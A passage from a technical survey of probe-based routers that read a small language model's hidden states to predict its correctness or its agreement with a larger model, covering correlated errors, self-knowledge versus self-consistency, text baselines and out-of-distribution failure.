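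The readers had 20 to 122 billion parameters, so even the smallest was large for a phone. The two smallest, GPT-OSS-20B and Nemotron-Nano-30B, averaged 0.798 and 0.790 on the large models with simple logistic probes, slightly below the embedding router. On the mixed set, GPT-OSS-20B did better than the embedding router (0.823) and Nemotron-Nano-30B did much worse (0.748). These comparisons are rough because the embedding router used a more elaborate network, and they don't establish that a 2-billion-parameter reader would beat a text embedding.

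The mixed set also allows a test of family resemblance, because its nine targets include all six readers. The table gives AUROCs for some of the reader-target pairs.

| Reader | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-OSS-20B | Nemotron-Nano-30B | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.831 | 0.802 | 0.826 | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Nemotron-Nano-30B | 0.757 | 0.735 | 0.746 | 0.750 | 0.765 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.864 | 0.844 | 0.879 | 0.882 | 0.890 |
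| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.864 | 0.852 | 0.886 | 0.883 | 0.892 |

GPT-OSS-20B's hidden states predict Claude Opus 4.6's success slightly better than its own. But readers differ in how accurate they are overall, and some targets are easier to predict than others. An expected AUROC that accounts for both is the reader's average plus the target's average, minus the overall average. When GPT-OSS-20B predicts itself, the expected AUROC is 0.831 and the actual AUROC is 0.826. None of the six readers predicted itself or a model in its own family more than 0.003 better than expected.

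So similarity between models in the same family adds almost nothing to predicting correctness here. Most of the useful information must be what *Masked by Consensus* (2026) calls public, meaning features of the question, such as its domain, that any model could detect.

Difficulty alone can't explain the router's success either. If a question's difficulty affected all models alike, the same model would always have the best chance of answering correctly, and the router could never beat it. To gain 10.9 points on the large models, the router needs information about which model is better at which questions, and that can only come from the training labels.

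A much simpler router shows roughly how much this kind of knowledge helps. It finds the 25 training questions whose embeddings are most similar to the new one and counts how often each model answered them correctly. On the large models, this lookup beat the best single model by 5.8 points, about half of the prefill router's gain. It gained 2.5 points on the small models and lost 1.9 on the mixed set. The lookup also picks up some of the questions' difficulty, so the experiment doesn't fully separate difficulty from this kind of knowledge.

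### From two forecasts of correctness to agreement

All these forecasts are about whether a model will answer correctly. But one prefill can provide forecasts for both the model that computed it and a larger model, which raises the question of whether the two forecasts together determine agreement.

Suppose that a question has one correct answer. Let p be the small model's chance of being right, t the larger model's, r the chance that both are right, and c the chance that their answers match when both are wrong. The chance that both are wrong is 1 − p − t + r, so the probability of agreement is

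A = r + c · (1 − p − t + r).

The two forecasts give p and t but not r or c, so they only limit A to the range from p + t − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) to 1 − |p − t|. The table shows this range for three invented questions. The middle columns assume that the models succeed or fail independently, so r = p · t.

| p | t | Lowest A | Independent, c = 0 | Independent, c = 1 | Highest A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
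| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

Good forecasts of whether each model will be correct are nearly enough to predict agreement on easy questions, but they help very little on hard ones, where agreement depends mostly on whether the models make the same mistake.

The two models run separately, so assuming independence would be safe if p and t were the exact chances for one particular question. But a probe gives the same forecast to many questions that it can't tell apart. Suppose half of them are easier, with chances of 0.9 and 1.0, and half are harder, with chances of 0.3 and 0.6. The averages are 0.6 and 0.8, as in the middle row of the table. Both models are right on (0.9 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.6) / 2 = 54% of these questions and both are wrong on 14%, compared with the 48% and 8% expected under independence.

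A probe trained on agreement labels avoids this problem because its labels reflect both shared difficulty and shared mistakes. For escalation, however, the two forecasts are enough, because the gain from escalating is t − p whatever the values of r and c.

### How often do two models make the same mistake?

The value of c varies with the test and the pair of models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports an average of 42% for 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions had ten options and random choice among the wrong options would give 13%. On HELM, where questions had four options, the average was the 60% mentioned earlier, and random choice would give 33%.

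Related models are more likely to make the same errors. On the HuggingFace data, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* finds that a shared developer raises c by about 7 percentage points and a shared base architecture by about 8. On HELM, two closely related Llama models, with 70 and 90 billion parameters, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Knowing that two models are related can therefore help predict whether they will agree, although it hardly helps predict whether a model will be right.

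How often two models give the same answer when both are wrong also depends on their accuracy. The same analysis implies that, other things being equal, two HuggingFace models one standard deviation above average accuracy match on 45% of their joint errors, compared with 38% when one is that far above average and the other that far below. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and also reports that mistakes become more alike as models improve. Figures for pairs of strong models may therefore overstate how often a small model shares a larger one's mistakes.

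Some wrong options are simply tempting, and models can choose the same one without being related. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this. They had 38 models answer the questions of ten benchmarks five times each. For each pair, they looked at the cases in which at least one model was wrong and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. If the pair's errors were independent, the expected share would be

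e₁e₂ / (e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂) · h,

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and h is the chance that two wrong answers from other models to the same question match. With error rates of 0.4 and 0.2 and h = 0.5, the expected share is 7.7%.

Tieman and Markou express the excess as κ, a fraction of the largest possible excess. Average values of κ were around 0.14, which would raise the 7.7% in this example to about 21%. Part of the excess may come from questions that are hard for both models, and part from a preference for the same wrong answer.

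They also measured how similarly two models write by compressing their texts together. The more space this saves, the more patterns the texts share. After a correction for character frequency, the pairs with the most similar writing had an average κ of 0.167, compared with 0.086 for the least similar pairs. Average κ barely varied with similarity in meaning (0.139 to 0.141). The texts were responses to open-ended prompts unrelated to the benchmarks, so models that write alike also tend to share errors on unrelated tasks.

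### How alike are small and larger models on the same input?

Three studies compare models of different sizes more closely, and at first sight they contradict each other.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked for single tokens that make a mathematical solution more likely to fail. At each position in a written solution, they had the model complete the text 64 times and counted how often it reached the right answer. A cliff token is one after which this success rate drops by more than 10 percentage points plus a margin for chance. In one example, a model factorising 1,092 wrote a second 7 where the correct factor was 3.

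Ko and colleagues call a cliff deterministic when the model gives the harmful token a probability of about 99% or more. Qwen3-8B had 46 of these. When they gave Qwen3-0.6B the same problems and partial solutions, its most likely next token was the same harmful token at 44 of the 46 positions. In the opposite direction, Qwen3-8B shared all 37 of Qwen3-0.6B's deterministic cliffs.

The models differed more at uncertain cliffs, where the harmful token is still a model's first choice but with less confidence. The 8B model preferred another token at 24 of the 0.6B model's 52 uncertain cliffs, and the 0.6B model preferred another token at 10 of the 8B model's 33.

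The near-perfect match at deterministic cliffs is less striking given that about two thirds of all the tokens these models write are near-certain in the same sense, and many must be obvious continuations that any related model would choose. The study does not report how often the two models agree at ordinary near-certain positions, so it is unclear whether they are more likely to agree on mistakes than on other near-certain tokens. A solution can also contain a cliff and still end correctly, as 32% did across the seven models in the study.

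*CritICL* (Wu, He et al., 2026) compared models by the kinds of error they make instead of by single tokens. It used GPT-4o-mini to label the reasoning failures in wrong answers to mathematics problems, then ranked each model's types of failure by frequency. The rank correlation was 0.79 between Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-72B, and 0.74 between Llama models with 1 and 70 billion parameters. Combining three small models from the same family raised the correlations to 0.91 and 0.88. Between the two families, they were only 0.43 and 0.46.

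Wu and colleagues suggest that models in the same family resemble each other because they share an architecture, tokenizer and training process, but they present this as plausible rather than demonstrated. Their figures also describe each model's overall mix of failures, so arithmetic slips could cause 30% of the failures in each of two models that never fail on the same question.

The third study suggests the opposite. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) gave Llama models of three sizes a description of a traveller, a departure airport and a list of 300 destinations. They asked each model to write down how likely the traveller was to choose each destination. The table shows how often, across 20 kinds of traveller, two models gave the same destination the highest probability.

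| Models compared | Same first choice |
|---|---|
| 70B and 405B | 30% |
| 8B and 405B | 20% |
| 8B and 70B | 5% |

With only 20 travellers, these percentages are imprecise, but agreement is clearly low. Sampling noise can't explain it, because each model's leading choices stayed fairly stable when the researchers repeated the request. Qwen and Mistral models seemed to differ less across sizes, but the researchers tested them with only one prompt. The Llama models differed by a similar amount when compared on a single prompt.

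### Why these results can all hold

The studies differ in what they hold fixed. Ko and colleagues give both models an identical partial solution and compare one token. If the models write their own solutions, they stop continuing the same text once they choose differently at any uncertain point. In mathematics, their solutions can still end at the same number because there is only one correct answer. The travel question has no correct answer, so even small differences in preference can change the result.

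Agreement also depends on how many plausible answers a question has. In the travel study, the 70B and 405B models gave their top destinations an average probability of about 17%, and the 8B model gave its top destinations 9%. If each model drew one destination from the distribution it had written, two draws would match at most about 17% of the time, even if both came from the 70B model. A test for identical answers would therefore count most such questions as disagreements even if the small and larger models had the same distribution.

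Low agreement can still be easy to predict. If the small model's prefill shows that the user wants a travel suggestion, a probe can confidently predict disagreement, and usually be right, without any information about which airports the larger model favours. Two models that agree on 98% of school mathematics problems may be very alike, but the probe has to find the 2% on which they differ. A high AUROC on a mixture of such queries may therefore come mostly from telling travel requests apart from mathematics problems.

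## Does the predictor read the model's own knowledge, or how hard the question is?

Telling travel requests from mathematics problems takes nothing specific to the small model, since a classifier that reads only the text could do it too. Hidden states are worth more if they also reveal how this particular model will handle this particular question. There are three main accounts of what a successful predictor reads:

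- Difficulty: features of the question that make it easy or hard for most models.
- Self-consistency: how strongly the small model favours one answer, whether or not that answer is right.
- Self-knowledge: information in the small model about whether its answer will be right, which an outside reader of the question lacks.

An agreement predictor could work fairly well under any of these accounts. Two models usually agree on easy questions, and an answer that the small model strongly favours is often right, so the larger model often gives it too. The accounts differ on which outside readers should do equally well, and on what to expect when the small model keeps repeating a wrong answer.

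| What the score reflects | Classifier that reads only the text | Probe on another model's hidden states | Score when the small model repeats a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | does as well | does as well | high if the question looks easy |
| Self-consistency | does worse | does worse | high |
| Self-knowledge | does worse | does worse | low |

Comparisons with outside readers can therefore distinguish difficulty from the other two explanations. Distinguishing self-consistency from self-knowledge requires questions that the small model consistently gets wrong.

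The studies that ran these tests all predicted whether a model's own answer would be correct. None of them measured agreement with a larger model.

### A model's own hidden states against another model's

*Masked by Consensus* distinguishes public information, which any model could extract from the question, from private information, which exists only in the model that will answer. It trains one probe on the target model's hidden states and another on a different model's hidden states for the same question. Both probes learn to predict whether the target model answers correctly. If the probe on the target's own states does better, those states probably contain private information.

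The targets were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each also served as an outside source for the other two, alongside an embedding model of similar size. Three datasets test factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA, and HotpotQA without its supporting documents), and two test mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). The researchers trained a logistic probe on the hidden state at the question's last token for every fifth layer, then averaged the probes' AUROCs.

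Across all questions combined, probes on a model's own states showed no reliable sign of private information. In mathematics, probes on outside sources did as well as probes on the model's own states. In factual recall, only Gemma's own states clearly beat the best outside source. But Gemma's states were also usually the best outside source for the other models, which suggests that they represent questions better in general.

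The overlap between models could produce this result even if private information existed. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A probe that perfectly detected whether Llama would be right, but had no information about Qwen, would still be right about Qwen on about 80% of the factual questions.

So the researchers also scored the probes only on contested questions, those that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because Llama is right whenever Qwen is wrong on them, and a retrained probe could detect Llama's success and reverse the prediction.

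The table gives the own-state probe's AUROC minus that of the best outside probe. It comes from an extended version of the test that adds Qwen3-32B as both a target and an outside source.

| Target model | Mintaka, all | Mintaka, contested | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, contested | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 | +0.023 | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 |
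| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.002 | +0.032 | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.005 | +0.016 | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.014 | 0.000 | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 |

In the original test with three targets, the own-state probe was significantly better on contested questions for all nine model and factual dataset pairs. When the 32B model was added as an outside source, the advantage remained significant in seven of the nine. The own-state probes had no advantage in mathematics. They were 0.004 to 0.011 worse on contested MATH problems, and outside probes did better at most layers on GSM1K.

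The factual advantage is close to zero in the early layers, appears about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, and then grows. This fits the researchers' explanation that the private information comes from retrieving facts, because each model has stored different ones. They suggest that the difficulty of a mathematics problem lies in its structure, which any model can represent. Timing may also matter, because the models wrote at most 32 tokens for a factual answer but up to 2,048 for a mathematical one, so much of what decides a mathematical answer happens after the prefill.

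Overlap could also have hidden private information in *LLM Router*, whose readers predicted themselves no better than they predicted other models.

The private advantage is small, and even with it the probes do poorly on contested questions. The published percentages imply that own-state probes had AUROCs of roughly 0.71 to 0.80 on all factual questions but 0.48 to 0.57 on contested ones. Even at the best layer, they reached 0.53 to 0.61 on contested questions.

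Part of the gap also arises because contested questions push the outside probe toward wrong predictions. The imaginary Llama probe would be right about Qwen on 80% of all questions but wrong on every contested one. A real outside probe has the same problem if it relies partly on signs of its own model's success. The gap is still evidence of private information, since a probe that used only public features would not have this problem. But the size of the gap overstates how much the target's own states add.

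The researchers also tested how much a question's named entities and nouns reveal by having the target model process only those words. Probes on the resulting states kept 54 to 75% of their advantage over guessing on the factual datasets and 76% on MATH, where a word like "eigenvalue" indicates an advanced problem. On GSM1K they did no better than guessing, because the people and objects in a school word problem reveal little about the calculation.

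### Why contested questions matter for escalation

As the invented example of 100 questions showed, escalation can change the number of right answers only on contested questions, where the system has to choose the model that is right.

Difficulty may be no help with that choice. Suppose that a question's difficulty d affects both models equally, so that the small model's odds of being right are e^(s − d) and the larger model's are e^(l − d), where s and l stand for the models' abilities. If the models succeed or fail independently at a given difficulty, the odds that the small model is the right one on a contested question are

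e^(s − d) / e^(l − d) = e^(s − l).

The difficulty cancels out, so a perfect measure of difficulty would have an AUROC of 0.5 on contested questions, however well it did on the full set. The difficulty of real questions doesn't affect two models so evenly, but the low AUROCs on contested questions are close to what this simplified account predicts for a probe that reads mostly difficulty.

Most of the models in *Masked by Consensus* were of similar size. If the small model is much weaker, the larger one will be right on most contested questions, and a system that escalated all of them would lose little accuracy. It would mainly need to separate contested questions from those that both models get right or both get wrong.

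### When the small model is consistently wrong

*Masked by Consensus* did not measure self-consistency, so the private information it found may only be how strongly each model favours its answer. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudever, 2026) tested whether models can learn to predict their accuracy or only their self-consistency.

They trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy on a multiple-choice question before answering it. Accuracy here means the probability the model assigns to the correct option. As in *RouteLMT*, they trained LoRA weights as well as a linear probe at the end of the network.

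Self-consistency needs no repeated sampling in this setting, because the probabilities of the options are available directly. Yax and colleagues measure it as

C = 1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, C is 0.88. The model's accuracy on that question is 0.97 if its favourite is correct and 0.01 if it is not, but C is the same in both cases.

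The questions covered science and other academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), medicine (MedMCQA) and arithmetic. The test questions came from topics absent from the training data, such as ophthalmology and philosophy. In arithmetic, the held-out topic was multiplication by a single digit, which is close to training topics such as single-digit addition and two-digit multiplication.

Before training, the confidence the models stated in words had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy on the test topics averaged 0.73. Yax and colleagues then showed that the predictions still had a systematic error. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy but 0.94 with self-consistency. They were high on questions the model almost always answered correctly, but also on many where it reliably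 picked a wrong option. They never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although the model's actual accuracy was often close to zero.

In arithmetic, the same model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with self-consistency. Models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy well on arithmetic, but on science and medicine their predictions followed self-consistency more closely than accuracy. The predictions of models trained on MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA followed self-consistency more closely on every dataset, including arithmetic.

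Similarity to the training data helps explain this pattern. The farther a test question was, on average, from the 100 most similar training questions, the closer the prediction tended to be to self-consistency rather than accuracy (correlation 0.49).

On the science and medical questions used for training, the models first learned to predict self-consistency and only later their accuracy on those particular questions. Yax and colleagues compare this later learning to what an outside observer could work out from a model's past results. By this account, accurate predictions on questions similar to the training data come from a record of successes and failures rather than self-knowledge.

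Self-consistency might be easy to read only because the last layer directly determines the next-token probabilities. To test this, the researchers repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network. Predictions became less accurate overall, with an average correlation of 0.55, but on science and medicine they still followed self-consistency more closely than accuracy. The main loss was the near-perfect predictions in arithmetic.

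A small model's probabilities can be as concentrated on a common misconception as on a true fact. This causes routing errors on the queries where escalation would help most. Suppose the small model gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.97 and the right one with probability 0.01, while the larger model is right with probability 0.9. The escalation gain is 0.89, close to the maximum. A predictor based on self-consistency will still give the query a high score, so the system will keep the wrong answer.

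An agreement predictor can partly overcome this problem because its labels come from the larger model's answers. If its training data contain similar queries, it can learn that the small model's strongly favoured answers on this topic seldom match the larger model's. The predictor is again relying on past results, though, and the findings of Yax and colleagues suggest that this will help little on other topics. An ordinary probe does not change the hidden states, so it is unlikely to detect consistent errors that this heavier training missed.

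### Can a classifier that reads only the text do as well?

Text classifiers are a strong baseline. In HARISSA's tests, one came within 0.08 AUROC of the prefill probes on the original model. Kazei made the comparison for Qwen3-1.7B with four text baselines. One used the words of the question, another used counts such as its length and number of digits, and a third added the subject area. The fourth also included the question's category (well known, obscure, or about events after the model's training data ended).

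The table gives the percentage of questions that each method classified correctly. "Commoner outcome" means always predicting the more frequent label.

| What the probe predicts | Commoner outcome | Best text baseline | Best hidden-state probe | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or not, all questions | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| Right or not, obscure questions only | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 |
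| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |

The correctness probe seems to gain 12.4 points over always predicting the more common outcome, but text features account for 10 of them. The hidden states add nothing on obscure questions, where Kazei's categories no longer separate easy from hard. On the full set of questions, the comparison is somewhat harsh on the probe, because an operator would not have Kazei's category labels for a new query. The best baseline without those labels reached 77.9%.

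Kazei also warns that choosing the best of 29 layers on a small dataset creates an advantage by chance, because some layers will score above average even if all are equally uninformative. When he shuffled the labels, leaving nothing real to predict, the best layer still beat a text baseline by 0.6 points on average, and by more than 1.3 points in one run in twenty. So a one-point lead is not evidence that hidden states help. Choosing the layer on separate validation data avoids the problem.

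Refusal is easier to predict than correctness because it depends only on what the model does, while correctness also depends on facts outside the model. Predicting refusals could also help predict agreement. All 147 of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals were on questions about recent events, and a larger model with newer training data might answer many of them. In those cases, predicting the refusal from the small model's prefill would also predict the disagreement.

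Results for one small model do not necessarily apply to another. On balanced samples of factual questions, half answered correctly and half not, Kazei found these average gains over the best text baseline:

| Model | PopQA (points) | TriviaQA (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +4.4 | +9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +5.8 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +24.9 | +21.3 |

Size does not explain the difference, since the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gains about as little as the smaller one. Gains of 20.8 and 17.7 points remained when Kazei removed Llama's refusals, so its probe was not only detecting upcoming refusals, even though Llama refuses far more often. Most of Llama's advantage also remained when he trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on another, so topic-specific patterns can't explain most of it.

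Kazei suggests that the two families differ because Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it had confidently answered wrong in tests. The technical reports for Qwen3 describe no such step. If he is right, training can put useful self-knowledge into a small model's hidden states. He did not compare versions of one model with and without this training, so other differences between the two families could also be responsible.

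### A text reader during early reasoning

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) gave the text classifier the same partial answer as the probe. The model was Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion parameters and is looped, passing each token through the same 48 layers four times. It had to decide whether a statement followed from a few facts and rules. The probe read the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, so it ran slightly later than a prefill probe. Kirin included only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point.

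On the first set of questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758 for whether the final answer would be right. The probabilities of the tokens written so far gave 0.515, and a simple word-based classifier gave 0.641. DeBERTa, a text model that Kirin trained on the same prompts and partial answers, reached 0.770. (This tie is fragile. When Kirin labelled each answer by the first conclusion it stated instead of the last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 and the probe rose to 0.777.)

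A second set of 1,164 harder questions tested the role of difficulty. Token probabilities combined with simple features of the question, such as its length and the number of rules, had an AUROC of 0.681. The hidden states had 0.683, and everything together had 0.734, a gain that was not clearly distinguishable from zero. DeBERTa reached 0.701. (One of the question features was the correct option, which an operator would not know.)

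Kirin then held difficulty fixed by comparing two answers to the same question, one right and one wrong. The probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, so its score reflected more than difficulty. But the word-based classifier did about as well, at 75%. In most pairs the model reached the wrong answer sooner than the right one, and the first words of its reasoning apparently showed signs of this.

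This test cannot work on a prefill probe, because two answers to the same prompt share the same prefill and so get the same score. Across questions in the second set, adding the hidden state at the last prompt token to the question features raised the AUROC by only 0.026, which again was not clearly above zero.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a similar result for finished answers. Ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as hidden-state probes did. It also found that crude rules for marking answers can make a probe look informative when it is not. For example, a rule that accepts any answer containing the reference name favours long answers, so a probe could do well by predicting length. *Masked by Consensus* used such a rule for its factual datasets, although its 32-token limit makes this error less likely.

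### What a fair test of an agreement predictor needs

A fair test would train a text-only classifier on the same queries and agreement labels as the hidden-state predictor. One could retrain HybridLLM for this, an earlier router that Qiao and colleagues describe as using DeBERTa to predict the difference in quality between a small and a larger model's answers. The comparison should also include simple baselines, such as query length and source dataset.

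The test also needs a probe on the hidden states of an unrelated model of similar size. If this probe does equally well, the predictor is using information available outside the small model, and the operator could probe whichever model is cheapest to run. An embedding model is a useful second comparison because it doesn't answer questions, so it can't get the same ones right as the small model.

Finally, the results should include a separate score for contested queries, where only one of the two models is right. The models always disagree on these queries, so AUROC for agreement is undefined. The score can instead test whether the predictor gives lower values when the larger model is right than when the small one is. A good agreement predictor may fail this test, since it should give low values in both cases, but a predictor that fails it can't prevent harmful escalations.

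One can test whether a predictor has learned anything specific to this pair of models by adapting the method of *Masked by Consensus* to include a second pair. The test would use only queries on which one pair agrees and the other does not. A predictor that has learned only which queries models generally agree on would do badly on these.

Such tests need many queries. Out of 1,000, perhaps 200 will be contested, and a weak small model may be right on only 20 of those. An AUROC of 0.6 would then have a margin of error of about 0.13, too wide to rule out guessing.

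## Where does the prediction fail on unfamiliar queries?

An operator trains an agreement predictor on queries collected in advance, but users may then ask about other things. A query is out-of-distribution if the training data contained nothing of its kind. On such queries, the prediction can fail in three ways:

- The score stops ranking queries correctly. Queries on which the models agree no longer score higher than the others, and AUROC falls towards 0.5.
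- The ranking holds, but all the scores move up or down together, so the threshold for escalation is in the wrong place.
- The predictor works as before, but the larger model is weak on the new topic, so agreement with it says less about whether the answer is right.

New training data can fix the first failure and new thresholds can fix the second, but fixing the third requires replacing the larger model with a better one. Most of the evidence comes from studies that predict correctness. Only ConsRoute and one study of clinical decisions predict agreement.

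### When the score stops ranking queries

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on one set of questions and tested them on five others. The probes predict whether a model's own answer will be correct. The researchers used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and read the hidden state h at the last token of the question. Their probe needs only averages:

w = μ₁ − μ₀, score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖.

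As before, μ₁ and μ₀ are the average hidden states over questions the model got right and wrong, and μ is the midpoint between them. The training questions came from TriviaQA. The table gives AUROCs, averaged over the six models. The text classifier is a logistic probe on an OpenAI embedding of the question, also trained on TriviaQA. Stated confidence is the percentage each model gave.

| Test questions | Hidden-state probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
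|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier is slightly better than the probe. A more flexible text classifier, built from decision trees, scores even higher on TriviaQA (0.86) but lower on cities (0.63). So comparing predictors only on familiar questions can favour one that does worse on unfamiliar ones.

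Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the probe detects a signal of the model's own competence. This is uncertain because the two predictors they compare differ in training method as well as input. The study also includes no probe on a different model's hidden states, the test that *Masked by Consensus* used to separate private from public information.

The best layer was between roughly the middle and the end of each network, from layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B to layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Early layers did poorly. The researchers chose each network's layer using 10,000 separate TriviaQA questions, and that layer was usually close to the best for the other factual sets too.

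On GSM8K, the probes do little better than chance at best, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.60. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that recalling facts and doing arithmetic rely on different internal mechanisms. But the same probes do well on questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?" and "What is 531 times 955?", so arithmetic alone can't be the obstacle. GSM8K problems take several steps. They also involve people and objects familiar to any model, such as a girl selling hair clips, so a probe that has learned to tell well-known names from obscure ones can't use that distinction here.

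The prompt also made this test unusual, because it asked for a final number at once and its three examples showed no working. The models got only 10.7 to 44.3% of the problems right, much less than such models achieve when they can reason in writing. The result therefore concerns multi-step problems that a model must answer without writing out the steps.

The hidden states contain some information about success on GSM8K, but it lies along a different direction from the one that predicts success on TriviaQA. Probes trained on GSM8K classified 65 to 67% of its cases correctly, compared with about 50% for probes trained on TriviaQA. Probes trained on the narrower sets also mostly pointed in unrelated directions, which suggests that each had partly learned signs of success specific to its own topic.

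### New datasets and new kinds of task

*Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents RouterXBench, which tests routers on familiar and new datasets. Llama-3.1-8B is the small model and GPT-5 the larger one. For questions with a reference answer, the label is whether the small model is right. For open-ended requests, it is whether a judge scores the small model's answer at least as high as the larger model's, so neither label measures whether the two models agree.

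Their own router, ProbeDirichlet, averages the hidden states over all prompt tokens at each layer and then combines the layers:

z = Σ αₗ zₗ,

where zₗ is the average at layer l. A linear probe reads z. During training, the weights αₗ vary at random around learned values, which stops the probe from depending on a few layers. Afterwards they stay fixed at their averages.

The training data contain 4,000 examples each from Alpaca (general instructions), Big-Math and MMLU, and the new datasets are Magpie, MATH and MMLU-Pro. The predictor's average AUROC falls only from 0.687 on the familiar datasets to 0.655 on the new ones, while the AUROC of a router that uses a text embedding falls from 0.595 to 0.552.

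Those averages are hard to interpret because each new dataset closely resembles one of the training sets, and some datasets are easier to predict than others. The AUROC falls from 0.68 on MMLU to 0.61 on MMLU-Pro but rises from 0.66 on Big-Math to 0.74 on MATH, and the rise is very unlikely to mean that the probe works better on unfamiliar problems.

A second experiment says more about unfamiliar queries. The researchers trained the same router on one, two or all three datasets, with these AUROCs:

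| Test set | Trained on Alpaca | Alpaca and Big-Math | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Magpie | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Big-Math | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| MATH | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| MMLU | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The router does little better than guessing on any kind of task missing from its training data, apart from a weak signal on MATH. Adding examples of that kind to the training data fixes this without harming predictions on the others. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that hidden states encode a shared notion of difficulty, but training on mathematics barely changed the AUROC on MMLU, which a shared notion should have improved. A single linear probe seems more likely to be able to hold several separate signals, one for each kind of task.

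Results for really small models are worse. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, the average AUROC falls from 0.65 on the familiar sets to 0.59 on the new ones, and on the humanities questions of MMLU-Pro it is 0.505. (Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.)

The same study also casts doubt on methods that rely on the last layer, such as ConsRoute. On the familiar sets, a probe on the last layer alone averaged 0.54, compared with 0.69 for all layers combined. Varshney and colleagues found almost no loss from using the last layer, but they read it at the last token, whereas the study's probe averages it over the whole prompt.

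### A ranking that reverses

Predictions can also become worse than guessing. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were given a task and a candidate program. The researchers looked for a direction in the hidden states that separates correct programs from incorrect ones. Because the programs were already written, these probes evaluate a finished answer rather than predict whether a future one will be correct. The test was to pick the one correct program out of four, where guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

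| Source of the training programs | Tested on BigCodeBench | Tested on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| The same benchmark | 52% | 50% |
| MBPP+, another benchmark | 35% | 43% |
| Simple tasks written by a language model | 22% | 42% |

These figures are averages over many ways of building the probe. When trained on the simple tasks, some versions picked the correct BigCodeBench program only about 10% of the time, so they systematically ranked incorrect programs higher. An escalation system with a reversed ranking would escalate the wrong queries.

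Ribeiro and colleagues then tried cleaner training data, in which the incorrect program was a copy of the correct one with a single bug inserted. On BigCodeBench, the probes separated new pairs of this type with 83% accuracy but picked the correct program out of four independent attempts only 20% of the time. Choosing the layer on the benchmark itself raised the 20% to 33%. High accuracy on held-out examples is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on other kinds of examples if the held-out ones were made in the same way as the training data.

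The best place to read the hidden state also differed between benchmarks. An average over the program's tokens worked best on BigCodeBench, while the last token was usually best on HumanEval. A setup that works for one kind of query may therefore not suit another.

### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

Suppose a system keeps the small model's answer when the agreement score is above 0.55. The table shows ten invented queries on a familiar topic and ten on a new topic, where every score is 0.20 higher.

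| | Familiar topic | New topic |
|---|---|---|
| Scores where the models agree | 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.45 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.65 |
| Scores where they disagree | 0.50, 0.40, 0.38, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.58, 0.40, 0.30 |
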